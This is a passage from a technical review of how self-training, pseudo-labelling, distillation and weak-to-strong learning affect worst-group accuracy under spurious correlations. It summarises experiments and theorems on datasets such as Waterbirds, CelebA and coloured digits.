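| Black people, toxic | 1,673 | 21.8 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Latino people, toxic | 282 | 28.2 | 25.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| White people, toxic | 3,254 | −9.6 | 33.9 | 40.6 | 24.0 |
| Asian people, not toxic | 633 | 27.3 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| Black people, not toxic | 1,879 | −8.3 | −11.3 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Latino people, not toxic | 511 | −13.8 | −10.4 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
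| White people, not toxic | 2,652 | 29.5 | 3.7 | −7.4 | 20.0 |

Balancing the data and adding labels reduced the number of groups that lost accuracy from three to none. But the losses did not follow group size, since in the unbalanced data the largest group lost accuracy and the smallest had the second-highest benefit ratio. Results for individual groups are also noisy because the test set held only a tenth of the comments, including about 28 toxic comments mentioning Latino people. The trend across groups is clearer, with the standard deviation of accuracy across the eight groups falling from 29.6 to 6.9 points as the number of labels rose from 200 to 1,200. Balancing the unlabelled data is impractical because it requires the labels that the data lacks.

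Self-training harmed the worst group only if that group's benefit ratio is negative. A low positive ratio still means that accuracy rose. Suppose one group rises from 90% to 94% when true labels would have given 95%, and another rises from 50% to 66% when true labels would have given 90%. Their benefit ratios are 0.8 and 0.4, so the "rich" group got a larger share of the gain that true labels would have given it. But worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points, four times the rich group's gain.

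### Distillation with the true labels available

Researchers can use distillation to isolate the effect of a teacher's labels by training the same student on the same examples with and without those labels. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues did this on ImageNet in *Teacher's pet* (2021), with a ResNet-34 as both teacher and student. The teacher's labels raised the student's average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered its accuracy on its ten worst classes by 2.6 points. Accuracy on the worst ten classes fell in all six combinations of teacher and student size they tried, by 0.4 to 3.8 points.

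They found the same pattern for demographic groups in Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Average accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but it fell by 2.4 points for Black women and by 5.9 for Asian men. They attribute the drops to the teacher's confident errors on some groups, which the student learns and sometimes makes worse. Rarity alone did not predict the harm here either, since distillation raised worst-class accuracy by 4.4 points on a version of CIFAR-10 with some classes made rare.

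Lukasik and colleagues proposed giving the teacher less weight on classes where it does badly on held-out labelled examples, and no weight on classes where it is wrong on average. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy on the worst ten classes from 54.7% with ordinary distillation to 56.4%. On ImageNet, the same measure rose from 22.0% to 23.2%, still slightly below the 23.6% of a student with no teacher. The weight depends on each example's true class, so the method can't be applied directly to unlabelled images.

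*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) measured worst-group accuracy directly. It distilled networks of five sizes on Waterbirds and CelebA, using ordinary training and several methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. Students trained without a teacher did better on the worst group by up to 7.5 points, although distilled students were usually slightly more accurate on ordinary test data. The gap was largest when the second-largest teacher was paired with the smallest student. When teacher and student were both the largest size, the distilled student was half a point ahead. Noisy Student never uses a student smaller than its teacher, so the largest losses in this experiment may not apply to it.

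A student's stability also seems to depend on what it copies from the teacher. Pseudo-labels carry only the teacher's outputs, and *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) found that students trained only to match outputs were less stable under strong spurious correlations than students that also matched the teacher's internal layers.

### Repeated rounds

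If each student becomes the next teacher, errors can accumulate. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained long sequences of classifiers on generated images, each labelled by the previous classifier. On two datasets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations, and the gap between the groups' error rates widened. Mixing in real data or filling each batch more evenly across groups and classes slowed the decline. When they scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was nearly 100% and the classifier appeared to treat the groups almost equally. A practitioner who checks a student only on pseudo-labelled data could therefore miss both the drop in accuracy and the wider gap between groups.

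This experiment is harsher than Noisy Student, which runs about three rounds and keeps the human-labelled images in every one. Amplification is also not inevitable. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) links lower amplification to models whose outputs behave like samples from the training distribution, and finds that many image classifiers' outputs do. In Waterbirds, 1.6% of the birds on land are waterbirds. A classifier that labels 1.6% of new land photographs "waterbird" keeps the same correlation between bird and background in its pseudo-labels, while one that uses only the background makes the correlation perfect. But the first classifier may put its few "waterbird" labels on the wrong photographs, so a stable correlation does not guarantee accuracy on the minority group.

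Language models show a related effect when they train on text they generated. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on its own versions of professional biographies. They tested how well it identified people's occupations and measured the gap between men and women with a score that is zero when the model recognises each occupation equally often for both.

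| Training text | Round | Accuracy | Gender gap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0 | 80.1% | 13.2 |
| Model continues real openings | 1 | 80.8% | 15.8 |
| Model continues real openings | 4 | 81.9% | 20.4 |
| Model continues real openings | 5 | 77.4% | 19.4 |
| Model writes whole biographies from examples | 2 | 78.9% | 18.8 |
| Model writes whole biographies from examples | 5 | 71.7% | 13.5 |

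In the first setting, the gap grew by half over four rounds while accuracy rose slightly. In the second, the gap widened and then shrank almost to its original size as the model became worse overall. This is only indirect evidence about self-training, because generated biographies are not pseudo-labels, but it is another case where average accuracy did not reveal a widening gap.

Keeping the labels fixed may limit such loops. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a mathematics model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, and training increasingly rewarded agreement even when the answers were wrong. Training was more stable, with comparable performance, when the labels were computed once from a fixed earlier model. Noisy Student also fixes its labels for a whole round, but those labels still contain the teacher's errors about a minority group.

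### What the noise does for each group

Noise lets a student differ from its teacher, but it helps a minority group only if it disturbs the spurious feature more than the core one. A teacher that labels the Waterbirds training photographs entirely by background produces pseudo-labels that match the background every time and the bird 95% of the time. If both are visible, the background is the better predictor, and the student can fit the pseudo-labels without using the bird. If the noise hides the background in half of the copies, the bird is the best remaining predictor in those copies, so the student has to learn it. If the noise instead blurs the bird and leaves the background clear, the student will depend on the background even more.

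Noisy Student's noise does not specifically target the background, so whether it disturbs the background more than the bird has to be tested. Xie and colleagues' ablation measured the effect of noise only on overall accuracy. Zhu and colleagues reported accuracy by group but did not vary the noise. In their bound, good augmentation makes the examples count as more nearly independent, which shrinks the last term but leaves the teacher's errors, η, unchanged. They expect poor augmentation to be a major source of disparity.

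### What a confidence threshold does to group shares

Many methods keep only confident pseudo-labels, and this changes the mix of groups. If a minority has share α of the pool, a fraction r of its examples pass the threshold, and a fraction R of the majority's pass, then its share of the selected data is:

αr / (αr + (1 − α)R)

If the minority group makes up 5% of the data, r = 50% and R = 90%, its share after filtering is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.855), or 2.8%. The filter therefore cuts the minority's share almost in half before the student begins training.

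The filter may still improve the labels that remain. If the teacher labels 60% of minority examples correctly overall but 80% of those that pass the filter, the share of wrong labels within the group falls from 40% to 20%. Whether the student benefits depends on whether the more accurate labels outweigh the group's smaller share of the training data. Filtering does the most damage when the teacher assigns high confidence to its wrong labels, because the filter then keeps them and discards correct ones.

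Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how each group's share changed on CelebA in *Spread Spurious Attribute*. They knew every person's hair colour and used very few gender labels to train a model to predict gender. Blond men made up 0.83% of the pool but 0.68% of the images above a fixed confidence threshold, a smaller loss than in the worked example. However, 15,344 blond people passed the threshold with the pseudo-label "woman", and the pool contained only 15,240 blond women. The model must therefore have confidently mislabelled at least 104 of the 906 blond men.

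One response is to set a separate threshold for each class. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026), on image segmentation, lowers the threshold for classes the model has learned poorly and raises it for classes it predicts too often. Either adjustment alone gave a recall of 76 to 77% on rare classes, and both together gave 86.4%. But in *Fairness Without Labels* (2025), which trained models to classify faces by gender, adaptive thresholds made accuracy fluctuate when the training data was extremely imbalanced. A fixed threshold of 0.9 with equal numbers of pseudo-labels for each gender worked better, cutting the accuracy gap between women and men to 5 points.

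Per-class thresholds do little for a minority group within a class. If the model misclassifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the image has to pass the landbird threshold, and balancing the two classes will not correct the label.

### Pseudo-labelling the spurious attribute instead

Nam and colleagues' method, Spread Spurious Attribute, uses pseudo-labels for the spurious attribute instead of the class. It assumes that every training example has a class label and that a small additional set also has spurious-attribute labels. The method predicts the missing attributes, which gives every example an estimated group, and then trains the model to perform well on the worst group.

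1. Divide the training examples into three parts. Train an attribute predictor on two parts and half of the group-labelled set, and use the other half to tune it.
2. During this training, add the predictor's own confident pseudo-labels, with a separate threshold for each group. The threshold for the smallest group is 0.95. The others are set so that no group contributes more examples than the smallest one.
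3. Predict the attribute for the third part, which the predictor has not trained on. Repeat until every part has pseudo-labels.
4. Run group DRO on all the training examples, using the estimated groups.

Holding out a part in step 3 prevents the predictor from labelling images on which it has already reinforced its own predictions. The thresholds in step 2 are strict for large groups. In one CelebA run, only 2,426 of more than 108,000 examples contributed to training, and 29.5% of those 2,426 were blond men.

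The table compares how accurately the predictor identifies gender with and without these thresholds, when it had only eight group-labelled blond men and trained on four of them.

| Group | No pseudo-labels | Fixed threshold | Group-wise thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not blond | 88.0% | 92.2% | 83.3% |
| Man, not blond | 89.7% | 94.2% | 90.6% |
| Woman, blond | 96.3% | 98.4% | 92.7% |
| Man, blond | 68.7% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

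Ordinary pseudo-labelling raised accuracy by two to five points in the three larger groups but did not help the smallest, whose 0.9-point loss could be due to chance. This is the clearest example here of self-training raising the average while leaving a minority group behind. With about twice as many labels, though, the fixed threshold raised accuracy on blond men too, from 70.4% to 76.4%, and group-wise thresholds raised it to 83.6%. A somewhat better starting model was enough for ordinary pseudo-labelling to help this group, which fits Zhu and colleagues' analysis.

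The next table gives the final classifier's worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and its spurious attribute is the presence of negating words. CivilComments contains online comments labelled for toxicity.

| Dataset | ERM | Spread Spurious Attribute, full group-labelled set | Spread Spurious Attribute, 5% of that set | Group DRO, all group labels |
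|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 89.0% (92.2%) | 87.1% (92.6%) | 89.2% (91.8%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 89.8% (92.8%) | 86.7% (92.8%) | 88.5% (93.1%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 76.6% (79.9%) | 76.5% (80.4%) | 76.6% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 69.9% (88.2%) | 69.5% (89.1%) | 69.1% (87.7%) |

With the full group-labelled set, the method matches group DRO to within about a point. Nam and colleagues say that comparable results require group labels on only 0.6% to 1.5% of the samples, depending on the dataset (993 images for CelebA). The estimated groups don't have to be perfect. In the 5% setting, the predictor was wrong about roughly a quarter of blond men, but worst-group accuracy still reached 86.7%.

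The method solves a narrower problem than self-training does. Someone must know which attribute is spurious, and every training example needs a class label, so the method reduces group annotation but doesn't use images without class labels. Knowing the groups can also help when the target labels are pseudo-labels. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, a 2025 paper on semi-supervised regression, tested its method on synthetic data whose pseudo-labels were biased for only one group. Given a group indicator, this method matched or outperformed every baseline, and its lead grew as the bias increased.

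An existing attribute detector can replace the group-labelled set. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) used a pre-trained detector to pseudo-label speakers by gender. This reduced the gap in true positive rates between women and men by 29%, while accuracy fell by less than 1.5%. For race and age, the paper grouped recordings into 16 clusters without attribute labels and reweighted the clusters. The gap fell from 0.183 to 0.147 for race and from 0.153 to 0.140 for age, while accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.7%.

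## When self-training removes a spurious feature

Self-training can also make a model rely less on a spurious feature, provided the unlabelled data breaks the correlation. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved this for one kind of shift. The spurious feature predicts the label in the labelled source data. In the unlabelled target data, it is independent of both the label and the core features, as if someone had pasted each bird onto a random background. They suggest that Noisy Student's gains on ImageNet may have come partly from this effect, because its unlabelled photographs were more diverse.

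### A linear model trained to be confident

Each input has core features x₁ and spurious features x₂, and the classifier gives it the score

t = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

The classifier predicts class +1 when its score t is positive and class −1 when t is negative, and it is more confident the further t is from zero. The algorithm has no information about which features are spurious. In the target data, the two classes are equally common, and x₂ has the same zero-mean Gaussian distribution in both.

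Entropy minimisation trains a classifier to be confident on unlabelled data. Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is, so it peaks where the classifier's raw output t is 0 and falls towards zero on either side. Chen and colleagues replaced entropy with a simpler function of similar shape, exp(−|t|), and minimised its average over the target data. After each step they rescaled the weight vector to length one, because larger weights would lower the loss without changing any predicted label.

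Entropy minimisation is equivalent to pseudo-labelling in which the classifier relabels every example before every step. The pseudo-label y is +1 if t is positive and −1 if t is negative, and the supervised loss is exp(−yt). Just after labelling, yt equals |t|, so the supervised loss and the entropy loss have the same gradient.

Noisy Student keeps its labels for a whole round, so this equivalence does not strictly cover it. Chen and colleagues found only a small difference in a simulation with Gaussian data, where they relabelled once every 50 passes and discarded the least confident examples. Both methods raised target accuracy from 95.9% to 97.5% and reduced the weights on two spurious features from 0.33 to zero.

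### Why the spurious weight shrinks or grows

When one bird is shown against different backgrounds, its core features contribute a fixed amount m to the score t, and the spurious feature adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The value of s increases with the spurious weight. The table gives the expected value of exp(−|t|), calculated from the Gaussian distribution.

| Core score m | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
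|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.699 | 0.523 | 0.336 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.408 | 0.405 | 0.306 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.148 |

At m = 3, raising s from 0 to 1 raises the expected loss from 0.050 to 0.081, so training shrinks the spurious weight. Nearly all the scores are positive, where the loss curve is convex. Moving a score towards zero therefore raises the loss more than moving it the same distance away lowers it, so noise raises the average loss. At m = 0, the loss is at its peak of 1 when s = 0. Noise in either direction lowers it, to an average of 0.52 at s = 1, so training enlarges the spurious weight.

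The threshold for m between these cases depends on s and is about 0.76 at s = 0.5 and 1.3 at s = 1. An image with m = 1 therefore pushes the spurious weight down at s = 0.5 and up at s = 1. The more a classifier already relies on the background, the stronger the core score must be for training to reduce that reliance.

A version with only two backgrounds shows the effect on groups. Suppose every waterbird has a core score of 3, a water background adds a, and a land background subtracts a. If a = 1, the scores are 4 on water and 2 on land. The classifier labels both birds correctly but is less confident about the one on land. Its loss is higher and changes faster with the score, so that bird has more influence on the next training step, and a shrinks. If a = 4, the scores are 7 and −1. The bird on land is now labeled a landbird, and a larger a makes the classifier more confident about both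 photographs, so a grows.

The result also depends on how often waterbirds appear on each background in the target data. If they are equally common on both backgrounds and the classifier is right about all of them, the two pulls balance only at a = 0. If 95% are on water, as in the Waterbirds training set, the pulls balance at a = ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.5. Training then leaves the classifier partly reliant on the background even though every pseudo-label is correct.

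### The theorem and its two failure cases

Chen and colleagues give two examples in which self-training makes the classifier rely more on the spurious feature. In one, the classifier ignores the core features, so m = 0 for every image and a larger spurious weight always lowers the loss.

The other example shows that a low initial loss is not enough for self-training to remove a spurious feature. Suppose 90% of images have a core score of 10 and the remaining 10% have a core score of zero. The majority has almost no loss left to reduce, so it hardly affects training. The minority's loss falls as the spurious weight s grows, and raising s from 0 to 1 cuts the average loss over all images from 0.10 to 0.05. If the majority's core score were 3 instead, its effect on training would outweigh the minority's at s = 1, and s would shrink. So when the classifier is very confident on the majority, the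 examples whose core features it cannot read can determine whether the spurious weight grows.

The main theorem rules out both cases with three assumptions:

1. In the target data, the core features form a mixture of clusters. Viewed along any direction, each cluster has a single peak and a limited width, and its density does not change abruptly.
2. The clusters are well separated, so that some classifier using only the core features has a loss of at most τκ. Here τ is the smallest cluster's share of the data, and κ is a number that depends on the clusters' shapes.
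3. The initial classifier also has a loss of at most τκ on the target data. At least half the length of its weight vector is on the core features, and the spurious features add little variance to its score.

Under these assumptions, gradient descent with small enough steps brings the spurious weight below any chosen ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). With a finite sample, the number of unlabelled examples needed grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many.

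The theorem's limit on spurious variance is strict. Chen and colleagues mention 0.03 as a workable constant, which would keep s below about 0.17. The table shows that the spurious weight can shrink even when s starts much higher, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Rare kinds of example make the conditions harder to meet. If the smallest cluster makes up 1% of the target data, the initial loss must be ten times lower than if it makes up 10%. The clusters are defined by core features, not backgrounds, so such a cluster would be something like a rare species of bird.

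The theorem concerns the spurious weight and does not bound the final accuracy. Once the spurious weight is zero, however, a bird's score no longer depends on its background. In this model, birds of one kind have the same core features on every background, so the classifier is equally accurate on waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy then equals accuracy on the harder class. For a simpler case with one Gaussian core feature, Chen and colleagues proved that a sufficiently accurate initial classifier converges to the best possible one, which is equally accurate on both classes. Its worst-group accuracy therefore equals its average accuracy.

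### Experiments on faces and coloured digits

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks, which lie outside the theorem. All the figures are average accuracies on the target data.

| Task | Trained on source | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 81% | 88% |
| Coloured digits, two classes | 94% | 96% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes, correlation 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes, correlation 0.97 | 72% | 67% |

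In the ten-class tasks, each source image had a colour from its digit's usual range with probability 0.95 or 0.97, and a random colour otherwise. In the target data, all colours were random. Of the 20,000 source images used for training, about 900 had an unusual colour in the first case and about 540 in the second. Self-training raised accuracy by nine points in the first case and lowered it by five points in the second, although the two cases differed by only about 360 unusually coloured labelled images. The weaker source classifier was still 98% accurate on source data, so its source accuracy did not reveal the problem.

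Target accuracy in these tasks approximates minority-group accuracy, because about 90% of target images have a colour that was unusual for their digit in the source data. But it is an average, so it could be high even if accuracy is poor on a few combinations of digit and colour.

In the two-class task, digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, self-training corrected the predictions for 349 of 10,000 test images and made 86 correct predictions wrong. Chen and colleagues also recoloured each image many times and recorded the mean and spread of its scores. According to the theory, self-training should move the mean away from zero without changing its sign, and shrink the spread. This happened for 9,251 images, including 271 of the corrected ones and 45 of those that became wrong.

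This pattern also suggests that self-training should raise accuracy mainly on images that break the source correlation and lower it mainly on images that follow it. If an image's mean score is on the correct side but the classifier got it wrong, its colour must have been misleading, and self-training tends to correct the prediction. If the mean is on the wrong side but the classifier got the image right, the colour must have helped, and self-training tends to make the prediction wrong. Worst-group accuracy would therefore rise if the images that break the correlation form the worst group. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues did not report accuracy by group.

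The CelebA experiment reversed the usual task by predicting gender, with hair colour as the spurious feature. The source data contained 1,250 blond men and 1,749 non-blond women, so hair colour predicted gender perfectly. The 57,000 unlabelled target images had CelebA's natural mix, in which about 55% are blond women or non-blond men, two groups absent from the source data. A random sample of the images whose predictions self-training corrected consisted mostly of these two groups and of people with hats or unusual hairstyles, which is good evidence that the network learned to rely less on hair colour.

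But hair colour was also correlated with gender in this target data, in the opposite direction from the source. About 24% of women in CelebA are blond, compared with 2% of men. After removing the rule "blond means man", self-training could have begun to teach the model the opposite rule. That would lower accuracy on blond men, who are too rare to affect the average much. Chen and colleagues kept the labelled source images in the training loss, which would have worked against this, but the rise from 81% to 88% does not show whether the model began to learn the opposite rule.

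### A later test with worst-group accuracy

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reported worst-group accuracy for several methods of test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model on unlabelled test data as it arrives. Tent, a standard method, minimises entropy on every batch, and EATA does so only on images with low entropy. SENTRY also checks whether altered copies of an image get the same prediction. The paper compared these methods with its own, DeYO. Each column of the table gives average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second.

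| Method | Waterbirds | Coloured digits, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.2% / 64.9% | 63.4% / 20.1% |
| Tent | 83.0% / 54.1% | 57.1% / 9.8% |
| EATA | 82.4% / 52.4% | 60.8% / 18.0% |
| SENTRY | 85.8% / 60.9% | 63.2% / 15.8% |
| DeYO | 87.4% / 73.9% | 78.2% / 67.4% |

On Waterbirds, Tent lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 11 points while the average fell by 0.2. SENTRY raised the average by 2.6 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 4. The coloured digits were a harder test than Chen and colleagues' because the test data reversed the correlation between colour and class. The Waterbirds test set, by contrast, meets Chen and colleagues' central condition, since each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

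Meeting that condition was therefore not enough to protect the worst group. But the experiment also differed from the theorem's setting in that about 78% of the test images show landbirds, whereas the theorem assumes equal classes, and the methods updated only the normalisation layers of a deep network. The starting classifier may also have relied too heavily on the background. In the worst group, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy, and heat maps suggested that the network's confident mistakes depended more on the background than its confident correct answers. Such images resemble the two-background example with a = 4, where more confidence means more reliance on the background. The paper also calls Chen and colleagues' assumptions impractical because they require an accurate source model and target data without the spurious correlation.

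DeYO also tests whether each prediction depends on the object's shape. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them to destroy the shape, and trains on the image only if the predicted class becomes much less probable. This removes many images that the network classified by background, but it assumes that shape is a core feature. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that only about 60 to 70% of the images DeYO selected had correct predictions. Their method adds a second check, which changes an image's style but not its content. If a prediction changes when the patches are shuffled but not when the style is changed, the method minimises its entropy. In the opposite case, it maximises the entropy so that the model becomes less sure of a probable mistake.

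### How correct labels can spread to a minority group

Chen and colleagues' explanation does not involve distorted images, which are central to Noisy Student and FixMatch. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, explain how a student trained to give similar images the same label can correct its teacher. They call two images neighbours if some alteration of one nearly coincides with some alteration of the other. Their main assumption, expansion, is that every small set V of images within a class has a neighbourhood at least c times as large:

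P(neighbourhood of V) ≥ c × P(V)

Suppose the teacher mislabels the images in V, and the student copies those labels. If the student is also consistent between neighbours, it must give the same wrong label to V's correctly labelled neighbours. These neighbours outnumber the images in V, so copying the mistakes causes more disagreement with the teacher than correcting them does. The best student therefore corrects most of the mistakes.

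The theorem requires the teacher to mislabel less than a third of every class, and c must be above 3. It also uses μ, the share of images that some alteration could carry into another class. The student's error is then at most:

2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

If c = 5, μ = 0.1% and the teacher mislabels 10% of each class, the student's error is at most 5.25%. This bound limits only the overall error, not the error on each group.

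Whether self-training helps a minority group depends on the group's neighbours. In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of waterbirds are on land. Suppose a teacher labels all of these as landbirds. With an expansion factor of c = 5, their neighbourhood must contain at least 25% of all waterbirds, so at least 20% of all waterbirds must be both in the neighbourhood and on water. Flipping a photograph or changing its contrast creates few such neighbours because the background stays the same. Cropping closely around the bird could create many, because the crops would show little background. If no alteration links the two groups, expansion fails, and a student can label every waterbird on land as a landbird while its predictions remain perfectly consistent across alterations. Alterations that hide the bird are worse, because they link waterbirds on land to landbirds on land, which helps the wrong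 label spread.

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, extended the argument to source and target data with different subpopulations. They pair each part of the source data with a part of the target data from the same class and assume expansion within each pair. The teacher can be wrong about the entire target part, but on the source part it must choose the correct class more often than any other, by a margin γ. Among sufficiently consistent classifiers, the algorithm picks the one that agrees most with the teacher on the source data, and the correct label spreads from the source part of each pair to the target part.

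Consistency can therefore spread the correct label through a minority group in two cases: the teacher is right more often than wrong on the group itself, or the group is connected to a larger set on which the teacher is mostly right. Of Sagawa and colleagues' two ERM networks on Waterbirds, one meets the first condition, with 60% accuracy on its worst test group and so a margin of 0.2. The other does not, with only 21% accuracy. If the second network's worst group had no connection to the others, consistency would spread the wrong label through it.

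Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee may be too weak to protect a small group. If r is the largest factor by which any part's share grows from source to target, the target error is at most:

max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ

Landbirds on water are about ten times as common in the Waterbirds test set as in the training set. With r = 10, γ = 0.2 and c = 2, the bound is 1,200μ, which is below 10% only if fewer than one image in 12,000 has an alteration that changes its class. Cai and colleagues also state that their theorem allows some parts to be entirely mislabelled, as long as those parts make up a small share of the total.

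A third, unlabelled dataset can connect parts of the source and target data that are not neighbours, and Cai and colleagues prove a similar bound for this case. For example, photographs of waterbirds on beaches and in marshes might connect those on open water to those in forests. The choice of features can also bring images closer together. Cai and colleagues tested a task whose source and target images come from different subclasses of the same broad classes, starting from features learned by self-supervised pre-training. Training only on source labels gave 56.7% accuracy on the target data, and an adapted version of FixMatch gave 72.6%. This supports the idea that labels can spread to new subpopulations, although the paper does not report which of them improved.

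*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) comes closer to a guarantee for each group. It bounds the student's error separately on each part of the data, provided the teacher is wrong on less than half of that part. Wei and colleagues count an image as consistent only if every alteration leaves its label unchanged, but Lang and colleagues also cover students that give most examples the same label as most of their neighbours. They also show that one can estimate expansion from a finite sample.

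This was tested on film reviews, with a teacher that looked only for the words "incredible" and "horrible". The student was a linear classifier on pre-trained text features. The table gives the student's highest error on reviews the teacher had labelled, across five training runs.

| Reviews | Measured expansion | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
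| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

Lang and colleagues define expansion differently, so these values are not comparable with c above. The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but made no net improvement on positive reviews, where the teacher was already less accurate. If each class is treated as a group, self-training raised accuracy on the better group and slightly lowered it on the worst one. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies the same problem for groups defined by a spurious feature, with a student that trains once on a fixed teacher's labels.

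## How group shares affect a student trained on fixed pseudo-labels

Liu and colleagues studied a setting in which a teacher learns from labelled data with one minority share, then labels a pool with another share and never revises those labels. They found that adding minority examples to the pool helped the student when the teacher had learned from balanced groups, but usually hurt it when the teacher had learned from skewed ones.

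The setting comes from research on whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels and outperform it, which is known as weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns and colleagues introduced the question as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Here "strong" means better pre-trained. Unlike in Noisy Student, the student is given no true labels.

### How a student inherits its teacher's errors

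Liu and colleagues' theory concerns regression, where the label is a number. Each input has core features, which determine the label apart from random noise, and group features, which indicate whether the example is typical. The background corresponds to a product of the two. If waterbird and typical are +1, and landbird and atypical are −1, then a typical waterbird and an atypical landbird both have a product of +1, which stands for water.

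The teacher uses the core features and their products with p_T − 1 group features, so it estimates p_T coefficients for each core feature. The student estimates at most p_T for each. Both could represent the correct rule exactly by setting the products' coefficients to zero. The teacher's errors therefore come from fitting noise in a limited labelled set, and the student learns some of these errors from the pseudo-labels.

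Write η_L, η_U and η_test for the minority's share of the labelled data, the unlabelled pool and the test data. Let D be the squared distance between the two groups' means in the teacher's group features, divided by the variance within a group. According to the paper, the teacher's expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is proportional to:

p_T + (η_test − η_L)² × D

The first term comes from label noise and grows with the number of coefficients. The second comes from the spurious correlation and grows as the test mix moves away from the labelled mix. For a student with plentiful pseudo-labels and group features unrelated to the teacher's, the error is proportional, with the same constant, to:

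1 + (η_U − η_L)² × D

If the two models' group features overlap, the first term rises from 1 towards the student's own number of coefficients per core feature, and the second term also depends on the overlap.

Dissimilar features help because a student can only copy errors that its own features can represent. If the teacher's errors vary with a property of the background that the student's features do not capture, the student learns only the average error over the pool. This average is smallest when the pool has the same mix of groups as the labelled data, just as a fitted regression line is most precise near the mean of its data.

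Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a more general form of this argument for students that fit a linear model to fixed features. They split the teacher's error into a part that the student's features can express, e₁, and a part that they cannot, e₂. If A is the error the student would have with perfect labels, then:

student's error = A + ‖e₁‖²

teacher's error − student's error = ‖e₂‖² − A

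The student beats its teacher only if it filters out more error than its own limitations add. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, so teacher accuracy alone doesn't determine which teacher is best for a given student. They also construct two cases with the same teacher, inputs and pseudo-labels, where the student does better than the teacher in one and worse in the other. Unlabelled data cannot distinguish these cases, so a practitioner needs some true labels to tell which one applies.

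Early stopping can act as a filter, much as fixed features do. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a student stopped early learns the teacher's simpler components, up to the complexity of the target, while the rest hardly change from their starting values. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses training that changes the student's features and draws out what it learned in pre-training. This effect is absent from Liu and colleagues' theory, which keeps the features fixed.

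### The case in which the student loses

Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the labelled data, 10% of the pool and 50% of the test data, and the two models' group features are unrelated. The formulas give p_T + 0.01D for the teacher and 1 + 0.09D for the student, so the student is worse when D > 12.5(p_T − 1). If the teacher has one group feature (p_T = 2), the student is worse only when the group means are more than about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The table compares this pool with one that matches the labelled data.

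| Group separation D | Teacher's error | Student's error, pool share 40% | Student's error, pool share 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.05 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 12.5 | 2.13 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
| 20 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 2.80 |

More pseudo-labels would not rescue the student, since these figures already assume a plentiful supply.

The threshold follows from the paper's formulas, but the formulas do not fit a population made up of two groups. Average error on a mixture is a weighted average of the two groups' errors, so it must be linear in the test share, but the teacher's formula is quadratic. The discrepancy comes from the proof, where the matrix of average products of the group features contains η²μμᵀ, with μ the difference between the group means. For two groups with minority share η, this term should be ημμᵀ. The η² version describes a single population in which every example is slightly atypical.

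Correcting this term and leaving the rest of the derivation unchanged removes the loss in this case. Take the simplest student, whose features do not reveal the group at all, and let x = D/(1 + 0.24D). The errors become:

teacher: p_T + 0.02x

student: 1 + 0.09x

However large D is, x stays below 1/0.24, or about 4.2. The student's error is therefore below 1.38, while the teacher's is at least 2. In this case, the student's error never exceeds the teacher's even if the student's features reveal the group, as long as the two models' group features have nothing else in common.

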